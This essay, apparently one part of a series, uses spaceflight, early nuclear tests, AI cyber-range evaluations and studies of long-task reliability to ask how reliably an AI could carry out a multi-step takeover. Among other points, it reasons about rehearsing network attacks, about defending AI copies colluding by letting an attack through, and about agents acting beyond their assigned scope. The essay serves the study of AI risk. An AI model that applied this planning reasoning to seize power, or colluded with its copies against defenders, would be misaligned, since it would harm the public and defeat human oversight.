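Of the 47 spacecraft that space agencies launched to study Mars between 1960 and 2020, 22 (47%) clearly achieved their main goals. That figure depends on how one counts partial successes, since several of the others sent back some data. Of the 32 missions launched before 2001, 8 succeeded, compared with 14 of the 15 launched from 2001 to 2020, although two of those 14 lost a lander they had carried.

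Agencies improved partly because they could lose a probe and try again. After losing Mars Observer, NASA put a spare copy of its camera on the next Mars orbiter, where it worked for nine years. Newcomers could also draw on other countries' experience, which helped India and the United Arab Emirates reach Mars orbit on their first attempts, in 2014 and 2021. An AI could likewise learn from past coups and conquests, but it would have no successful world takeover to study.

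Even a perfect record in spaceflight would not carry over directly to a seizure of power, because space does not react to a plan. Mars has the same gravity whether or not the last probe crashed, so what engineers learn from one failure stays true for the next mission. But defenders change after an attack, as Ukraine did after 2014. The comparison with spaceflight is fairly close for any purely technical steps in a takeover plan, such as running computers or making machines, and it is much weaker for steps that need people to remain unaware or cooperative.

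## The first atomic and hydrogen bombs

Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before July 1945, so the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build atomic bombs during the Second World War, had to predict one from theory and laboratory measurements of its parts. Like the engineers of Mars missions, they were dealing with nature and not an opponent, but they had no earlier explosions to learn from.

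### Why only one of the two bombs needed a test

The project produced two kinds of bomb. In one, a gun fired a piece of uranium at another piece, and together they were large enough to explode. In the other, ordinary explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium from all sides. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without having exploded one before. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, explains that staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed both bombs, had tested every component of the uranium bomb and checked the nuclear part in experiments that stopped short of an explosion. The chance of a malfunction seemed tiny. Uranium was also scarce, and a test would have used up enough of it for a weapon.

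Los Alamos had planned to use a gun for plutonium too. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found signs that plutonium would start to react before the gun had brought the pieces together, and by July he had confirmed it. A method that suited uranium would have failed with plutonium, much as Ariane 4's software later failed on Ariane 5, but Segrè found the problem before a plutonium bomb was built.

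The squeezing method had more ways to go wrong, because dozens of detonators had to fire together and the pressure had to be even on every side. The bomb could fail even if each charge worked. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test of the plutonium bomb, wrote that experiments and theory were an "enormous step" away from a working weapon. He also feared that a dud dropped on Japan would lose the advantage of surprise and leave plutonium for the enemy to recover.

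The staff rehearsed what they could. In May 1945 they blew up about 100 tons of TNT, containing some radioactive material, at the test site in New Mexico. A stray electrical signal set it off a quarter of a second early, which lost them some data, and far more of the radioactive material rose into the sky than they had predicted. The last rehearsal, two days before Trinity, left them about as uncertain as before. They exploded a copy of the bomb that contained no plutonium, and according to *Trinity (nuclear test)*, magnetic measurements suggested that the real bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, worked through the night and concluded that the same measurements were consistent with a perfect explosion.

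### The forecasts for Trinity

Physicists measure the energy of a nuclear explosion, its yield, in kilotons, each equal to 1,000 tons of TNT. According to Wellerstein (2020), in *What if the Trinity test had failed?*, the scientists expected a yield of 4 to 5 kilotons but thought a few hundred tons was also plausible. Individual guesses in a betting pool varied much more (Science Musings, 1992). Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, bet on 300 tons, Bethe on 8,000 and Edward Teller on 45,000. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, bet on 1,000 tons. He recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he had no confidence in the physicists' yield calculations and that they had doubts about his explosives.

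The Trinity bomb exploded on 16 July 1945. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that the first official figure for its yield was 18.6 kilotons. Later estimates ranged from about 18 to 21 kilotons, according to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021), and a re-analysis published that year gave 24.8, plus or minus 2. Isidor Rabi, who had arrived late and bought the last number left in the betting pool on the yield, won with 18 kilotons.

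The physicists' working forecast was therefore too low by a factor of four or more. Trinity still counts as a success because the plan needed only a large explosion, and the laboratory had set one kiloton as the minimum for a usable weapon. If the forecast had been too high by the same factor, the yield would have been right at that minimum. An AI trying to earn money for a takeover might have similar room for error, since it might not care whether it earned twice or ten times what it needed.

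A single success was also weak evidence of reliability. A week after Trinity, Oppenheimer estimated that, assuming no component failed, the first plutonium bomb used in combat had about a 12% chance of performing below its best and about a 2% chance of yielding less than one kiloton. In 1946 he told President Truman that about one in fifteen bombs of this model would be a dud even if all the components worked.

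### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

One prediction about the bomb left no room for error. In 1942 Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, calling this "the ultimate catastrophe". He said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it. A small test could not settle the question because it would not create the same conditions, and a full-sized test would kill everyone if the fear was right.

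Bethe and others soon concluded by calculation that the fire could not spread. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946) later set out the argument in detail in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The fire could spread only if fusing nitrogen released more energy than hot electrons lost as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that nuclei would react almost every time they collided hard enough to touch, and that the energy released would stay where it was produced.

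Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to less than three to one at the most extreme temperatures. But only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much, and electrons in such a large volume of hot air would lose energy to light even faster.

This calculation was easier in one respect than forecasting Trinity's yield, because the physicists only had to know which of two quantities was larger. They could therefore replace each unknown with the worst value they thought possible. Other planners with poor data can do the same by choosing a plan that would work even if all their estimates were too optimistic. The method doesn't protect them from something they have left out. Konopinski and his co-authors acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and wanted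 more research because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this worry into a formula. If X is the event and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure.

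The same correction applies to a planner who is almost certain of success. An AI might calculate that its plan would work 999 times in 1,000. If there was a 1 in 20 chance that its picture of the world was seriously wrong, and the plan would then work only half the time, its real chance of success would be about 97%. The risk of failure would rise from 0.1% to 2.6%, nearly all of it from the chance that the AI's picture of the world was wrong.

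### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues' main example of a flawed model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the expected yield as 6 megatons, and other accounts give figures between 4 and 8. Bravo yielded 15 megatons, more than any other American test.

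The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked an ingredient. Of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, they counted on lithium-6 to help the reaction and expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but lithium-7 contributed a great deal. If this were right, Bravo would be a clear case of model error in one step of a chain. The ingredient was familiar, but nobody had properly measured how it behaved in the new conditions, and no earlier test had revealed the gap.

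Physicists' knowledge of how lithium-7 reacts with very fast neutrons was indeed incomplete. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that one of the first published papers on the subject came out on the day of the Bravo test. By July, the known size of the relevant effect had grown more than sixfold. But Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, say that the usual explanation of Bravo is false. The laboratory's modern computer models showed that lithium-7 added little to the yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, ran an independent check with their own models and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the 1954 calculations, perhaps in how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the true cause may never be fully known.

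Outsiders cannot easily check this because the models are secret, but the agreement between two laboratories makes the old account hard to defend. The new account also makes it look harder to predict a whole from its parts. One more laboratory measurement would have corrected the forecast if lithium-7 had been the cause. Bates and Chadwick's account implies that specialists blamed the wrong part for decades and that the measurement would have made little difference.

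| Test | Expected yield | Measured yield | Measured divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, July 1945 | 4–5 kilotons | About 21 kilotons | 4 to 5 |
| Mike, November 1952 | About 10 megatons | 10.4 megatons | 1 |
| Bravo, March 1954 | About 6 megatons | 15 megatons | 2.5 |
| Romeo, March 1954 | About 4 megatons | 11 megatons | About 3 |

The forecast for Trinity was off by a larger proportion than the forecast for Bravo. The forecast for Mike, the first large hydrogen explosion, was almost exactly right, but the next forecasts were still inaccurate, since Bravo used a different kind of fuel. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of catastrophic risks in physics, points out that Romeo, a later test in Bravo's series, was also larger than forecast.

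The people running the test had allowed for a larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, describe a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave 15 megatons as the upper limit for safety planning. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told aircraft to keep a distance based on a higher figure. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

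### The fallout

The forecast of the yield mattered less to people downwind than a mistaken forecast of the fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down after an explosion. Before Mike, the Americans had removed everyone from the test atoll and evacuated the nearest inhabited one. Hardly any fallout appeared after the explosion, and scientists could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. Many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, the calm upper layer of the atmosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. The planners of Bravo decided not to evacuate the neighbouring atolls, partly for this reason and partly to save money.

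The planners of the Bravo test added safety margins to the fallout forecast. They counted dust that would take up to 12 hours to land instead of 6, included smaller particles than before and widened the danger zone on each side. But they assumed that the dangerous dust would fall from a column about 15 miles wide. Bravo's cloud spread to nearly 100 miles across at the bottom of the stratosphere, and heavy grains of pulverised coral fell from it within hours. The safety margins did not correct the model's error about where the fallout would come from.

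Potentially lethal fallout began reaching uninhabited islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. The Americans evacuated Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik atolls over the following days, but about 665 islanders had already received too much radiation. The dust also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout covered 7,000 square miles, and the public outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

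Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a shift in the wind. The task force's weather officers objected that the winds had been close to their forecast. Kunkle and Ristvet agree with the officers, and argue that the fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the yield had been as planned. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the designers, but a later 7-megaton test supports their argument about the yield, because its cloud rose nearly as high as Bravo's.

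Mike was the obvious precedent for Bravo, since it had been similar in size and had taken place on a similar atoll, and it was the reason the planners felt safe. The missing 95% of Mike's debris was a warning, but the planners treated it as evidence that the debris was harmless when they did not know where it had gone. A scientist who studied Mike had reported possible fallout from the top of its cloud, but this seemed academic before Bravo.

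### Certifying bombs without exploding them

The United States exploded more than 1,000 nuclear devices before it stopped testing in 1992. Since then, officials have certified every year that its weapons would still work. Sandia Lab News (2025) reports that at least one weapon of each type goes through a plant in Texas, where engineers examine it and test it without a nuclear explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* explains that scientists also carry out experiments with nuclear material that stop short of a chain reaction, and use computer models to work out how the whole weapon would behave.

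The physicists of 1945 also had measurements of parts, but their successors can check a model of the whole weapon against the results of past explosions. If the model's predictions don't match those results, they know that something is missing, even when every part looks right. Popular Science's *What new insights about our first nuclear test reveal* reports that Los Alamos scientists have re-examined even Trinity with modern tools, and that such work helps them understand today's weapons.

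This is good evidence that specialists can predict how a whole system will behave from its parts once they have seen many similar systems, though nobody has confirmed the yearly certifications by exploding a weapon. In October 2025, President Trump ordered a return to nuclear weapons tests. In March 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command US nuclear forces, supported the latest certification, and Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that officials were still working out how to carry out the order.

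Confidence should be lower for new designs. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* warns that confidence in the arsenal may suffer if the government adds new weapons that it cannot test. The group campaigns against making more plutonium cores for such weapons, but its argument follows from the method itself, because past explosions can correct a model only for bombs that resemble the ones that exploded. Physicists working on a sufficiently different design would be in much the same position as the designers of Bravo, who had an accurate forecast of Mike but were using a new kind of fuel.

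## AI agents in simulated network attacks

Researchers can also test whether AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, can combine separate hacking skills into a complete attack. They test each skill separately, then let the agent attempt the whole attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. The agent can repeat the attack many times, so researchers can directly measure how often it completes every step.

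### From single skills to a whole attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

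AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

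The success rate on isolated tasks would have been a poor predictor of success on the whole chain. If an attack had 32 independent steps, each with a 73% chance of success, an agent would complete it about once in 24,000 attempts. But the steps of The Last Ones were presumably easier on average than the expert tasks, and the agent could try again when something failed. Success rates from the wrong setting can therefore make a plan look much harder or much easier than it is.

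Two months before this result, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts, that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". Agents gave irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The result does not contradict this, since an agent that succeeds in three of ten attempts is not reliable. But the judgement soon needed revising. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

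### Where the failed attempts stopped

The April figures contain a clue about how the attempts failed. Suppose that every step had the same independent chance *p* of success. Three completions in ten would then imply

*p*³² = 0.3, so *p* ≈ 0.963

An attempt gets through at least *k* steps with probability *pᵏ*, so the average number of completed steps would be

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² ≈ 18

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Its three full completions account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If the risk of failure were equal at every step, they would have averaged about 12. In the failed attempts, the model therefore seems to have passed the early steps fairly easily and stopped at particular obstacles later on. The results for Opus 4.6 also suggest this. It averaged 16 steps and never completed the chain, though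 with equal risk at every step, a model with that average should complete it about twice in ten attempts.

Both clues are weak. If the risk were equal, Mythos Preview's failed attempts would still get that far by chance about one time in 17, and Opus 4.6 would have no completions about one time in 11. Some attempts may also have ended because they reached AISI's limit on how much text a model could process in each attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. Cooling Tower provides firmer evidence of an obstacle. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

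How fast an agent can improve depends on where it fails. An agent that completes a 32-step attack three times in ten might make errors evenly across the steps, or it might always succeed at 31 of them and have a 0.3 chance at the other. In the second case, it could practise the one hard step and soon complete the attack almost every time. In the first, it would have to get better at every step.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three completions in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap of at least three completions. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think it was better. A small improvement at each step could explain the gap, since raising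 *p* from 0.963 to 0.984 doubles the completion rate.

### A network with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses in the network for an attacker to find, but a real network may have no way through. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

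Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that is well above the rates on The Last Ones in April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The people who built the defence made the bad forecast here, and GPT-5.6 Sol's record of complete failure would not have helped them make a better one.

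The models also formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is relevant to titotal's backflip steps because on Zero Energy the models collected the missing data during the attack. At least for digital steps, an agent may not need to practise a step beforehand if it can experiment safely when it reaches that step.

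*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. On a real network, a security team would have had most of a day to notice the activity. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test network was small and had no real users. It also had none of the neglected old equipment that many companies have, so a real company's network might be easier to attack in that respect, though harder in others.

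The low cost makes rehearsal practical on a scale that no conspirator has had before. Establishing 99% reliability for the entire attack would take roughly 300 successes in a row, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run. The attacker would need an accurate copy of the target, including how its defenders behave. Agents might also act outside the rehearsal. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents acted outside their assigned scope in 10 of 122 runs.

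### Attacks on defended networks

The main limit of AISI's results is that its simulated networks had no active defenders. In The Last Ones, an agent also lost nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI said in April that it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In July, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders and penalties for alerts, among other features. Zero Energy had software that automatically protects individual machines, but Zorz notes that it had no security team and no people or AI responding to incidents.

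Anyone trying to seize power should expect defenders to respond. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack, even an attacker who never failed at a step would finish only 19% of the time, and a 30% completion rate would drop to about 6%. The true effect could be smaller, because security staff may ignore or misunderstand an alarm, or larger, because people who suspect an attack can take measures that no simulated network includes, such as unplugging machines.

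Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that tests must now include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused hacking challenges they had earlier given to people using AI chatbots from 2025. Those participants almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. Agents using publicly available models from 2026 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A test that agents solve completely can no longer distinguish a good attacker from a better one. A test without defenders also leaves out the help that AI gives to the defence.

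Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with active defenders are more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent's success rate against one security team might therefore be a poor guide to its chances against another, just as the Turkish coup plotters of 2016 could not rely on what had worked in 1980.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran AI attackers on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders secured the machines, watched for intruders and responded during the attack.

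| Simulated network | Attack with no defender | Attack against an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Captured every target | Captured none, against the best defensive set-up |
| 30 machines | Captured every target | Captured none, against the best defensive set-up |
| Military, 16 machines | Took over all 16 | Took over none |
| Company, 13 machines | Took over 11 | Took over 45% fewer and advanced a third as fast |

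These effects are large, and they come from comparing the same networks under both conditions. But early detection was of little use when the defender responded badly. On the company network, a smaller AI defender noticed the attacker ten times sooner than the larger one. It then locked itself out of its own systems, and the attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of tests, in which AI attackers imitated five well-known state hacking groups in 20 attacks. Each attack faced an AI defender that had started work half an hour earlier. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, and all ten on a military network failed, whichever group the attacker imitated and whichever of two models defended. The overall success rate was one half, as it is for coups, but that figure would have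 misled anyone planning an attack on either network.

The military network's defense may have succeeded partly because each test lasted only about six hours. In the team's earlier work, an attacker facing no defender had needed about four hours to take over a company network and 48 hours of cumulative work to take over a military one. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating old ones well before the time was up. The lead researchers in both studies work for Alias Robotics, which builds AI for cybersecurity and supplied one of the defending models. The company therefore has an interest in showing that AI defenders work.

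The attacker in those 20 tests was Opus 4.6, which had completed on average only half the steps of The Last Ones. Newer models are much better attackers, but there seem to be no published tests of them against defenders who respond. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect the contest to stay fairly balanced as models improve, because both sides can use the same improvements. Their team's later results only partly support this, since on the company network the attacker won every time, even when the defender ran on the same model.

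The expectation also depends on the defending AI trying to stop the attack. That is a reasonable assumption when the attacker is a criminal or a foreign state. In an AI takeover, the defending systems might be copies of the attacker or systems it helped build, and they might let the attack proceed without raising an alarm.

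## Error build-up when AI systems carry out many steps

A plan to take over a country would probably need far more steps than the 32 in AISI's simulated company network. Researchers have measured how errors build up over many steps in ordinary work such as programming and arithmetic, where nobody resists the AI and a failed attempt does little harm.

### How long a task can an AI finish?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

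METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

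The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Doing many unrelated jobs doesn't lengthen a model's horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

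The best models are becoming too capable for the tasks used to test them. The suite METR adopted in January 2026 had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the runs were checked and scored.

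METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in estimates of how long the tasks take people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that large would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

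METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and most work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from Naam's method, which infers the METR horizons from an index of other benchmark scores. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. A takeover would involve a lot of messy work, so METR's figures probably overstate how long a stretch of it a model could complete.

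### A half-life for success

Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a simple rule for other levels of reliability in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the risk of failing is the same in every minute of human working time, success decays as a radioactive material does:

P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the half-life, which equals the 50% time horizon. This is the product formula for chained steps with each minute as a step. A model would complete tasks of about 0.32*h* with 80% reliability and tasks of about 0.0145*h* with 99% reliability. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives horizons of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the 18 minutes that Ord's rule predicts for the second figure.

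A model with a half-life of 40 hours would complete 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability, tasks of four working weeks about 6% of the time, and tasks of fifty working weeks about one time in a quadrillion. To complete one-week tasks with 99% reliability, it would need a half-life of 69 weeks, which would take six more doublings, or 22 months at the recent pace.

Ord has since abandoned the constant half-life. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Another analyst, Hamilton, fitted a more flexible curve, which can be written as

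P(success) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

If *κ* is 1, this is Ord's original rule. If it is below 1, more of the risk comes early in the task. Hamilton estimated *κ* at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The difference matters most far from the 50% point, as the figures for a 40-hour horizon show.

| Value of *κ* | Length done with 80% reliability | Length done with 99% reliability | Success on a 160-hour task |
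|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant half-life) | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| 0.9 | 11 hours | 22 minutes | 9% |
| 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |

A falling risk would therefore help an AI that was willing to gamble on a very long task and hurt one that needed near certainty on a short one. The 99% column is the least reliable because it extrapolates the curve well beyond the data. METR does not publish 99% horizons, since measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

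Zhao argues that the curve cannot show whether risk falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with the risk of failure constant within each task. An attempt would have a 28% chance of failing in the first hour, but an attempt that had survived ten hours would have a 7% chance of failing in the next hour. The chance would drop because most attempts at the tasks with the one-hour half-life would already have failed, not because the agent had become more reliable.

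Real tasks do differ in this way. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also reports that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, which a constant risk per minute can't explain. Ord's rule is still a fair rough guide near the 50% horizon, but a planner who used it to calculate the 99% horizon could be badly wrong.

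If failures depend mostly on the task, retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests. Rehearsal helps more, because an AI could find out which tasks it always completes and build its plan from those. This supports the reply to titotal that a competent AI would avoid "backflip" steps, which it can't complete reliably, but only if the AI can practise the tasks first.

### When one mistake leads to another

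Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately from planning by giving language models the knowledge and the plan that a long task needed. A small improvement in accuracy at each step greatly increased the length of task a model could finish. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps, even though the two accuracy levels would look almost equally good on a test of single steps.

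But the errors were not independent. Models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, so a lack of ability alone did not explain it. "Thinking", in which a model reasons before it answers, reduced the effect. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that Qwen3, an open Chinese model, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn in thinking mode.

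Even with thinking switched on, a model can be less likely to get the same steps right when the task is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small model with thinking switched on, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer was the starting number for the next step. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each length. When the chains ended after 24 steps, it got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chains continued to step 48, it got the first 24 right in 573. The drop was larger for a second open model, which got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chains had 96 steps than when they ended at 48.

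The steps themselves had not changed, so the later work made the earlier work less reliable. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers the model had to read. These were small models doing artificial sums, and a stronger model that could write a program would not need to do such sums itself. Still, the result suggests showing a model only what it needs for the next step.

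### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this remedy to its limit with a system called MAKER. It tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 discs need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575. Leading models working alone usually managed five or six discs, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

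MAKER treated each move as a separate small task. It prompted language models for the same move repeatedly until one answer had come up a fixed number of times more than any other, then made that move. It completed the 20-disc puzzle without error.

A short calculation shows why voting works so well. Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The original series has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

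1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead *k* | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically none |
| 2 | About 1 in 9,800 | Practically none |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the lead from three to four takes only about one more answer per move, because the right answer usually wins with no votes against it. A reliability of 0.99 per step gives a chain of only twenty steps an 82% chance of success without voting, but it is enough for a million steps if the system can vote at each one. With a *p* of 0.6, the same result would take a lead of 46 and about 230 answers per move, which is a lot of computation but possible.

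Researchers would need nearly 300 million moves without a mistake to confirm an error rate of one in 96 million by trial. The formula relies instead on an estimate of *p* and the assumption that errors are independent. If that assumption is wrong, the calculated reliability may be far too high.

### What voting cannot correct

Voting helps only when the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. Suppose the models share a misconception about one move, so that a single answer is right 40% of the time on that move and 99% of the time on every other. A vote that requires a lead of four would choose correctly on that move only 16% of the time. That one move in a million would reduce the chance of finishing the whole puzzle from 99% to about 16%. The two guidance computers on the first Ariane 5 had a similar weakness, since both ran the same faulty software.

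The puzzle also has several features that many steps in a seizure of power lack. These features make such misconceptions unlikely and ensure that a correct move works.

| What made the puzzle possible | An action that lacks it |
|---|---|
| A known method gives the right next move | Governing a country after capturing its ruler |
| The current position is completely visible | Judging which side officers will back in a coup |
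| A correct move always has the same effect | Persuading an official to cooperate |
| The position changes only when the system moves | Attacking a network whose defenders respond |

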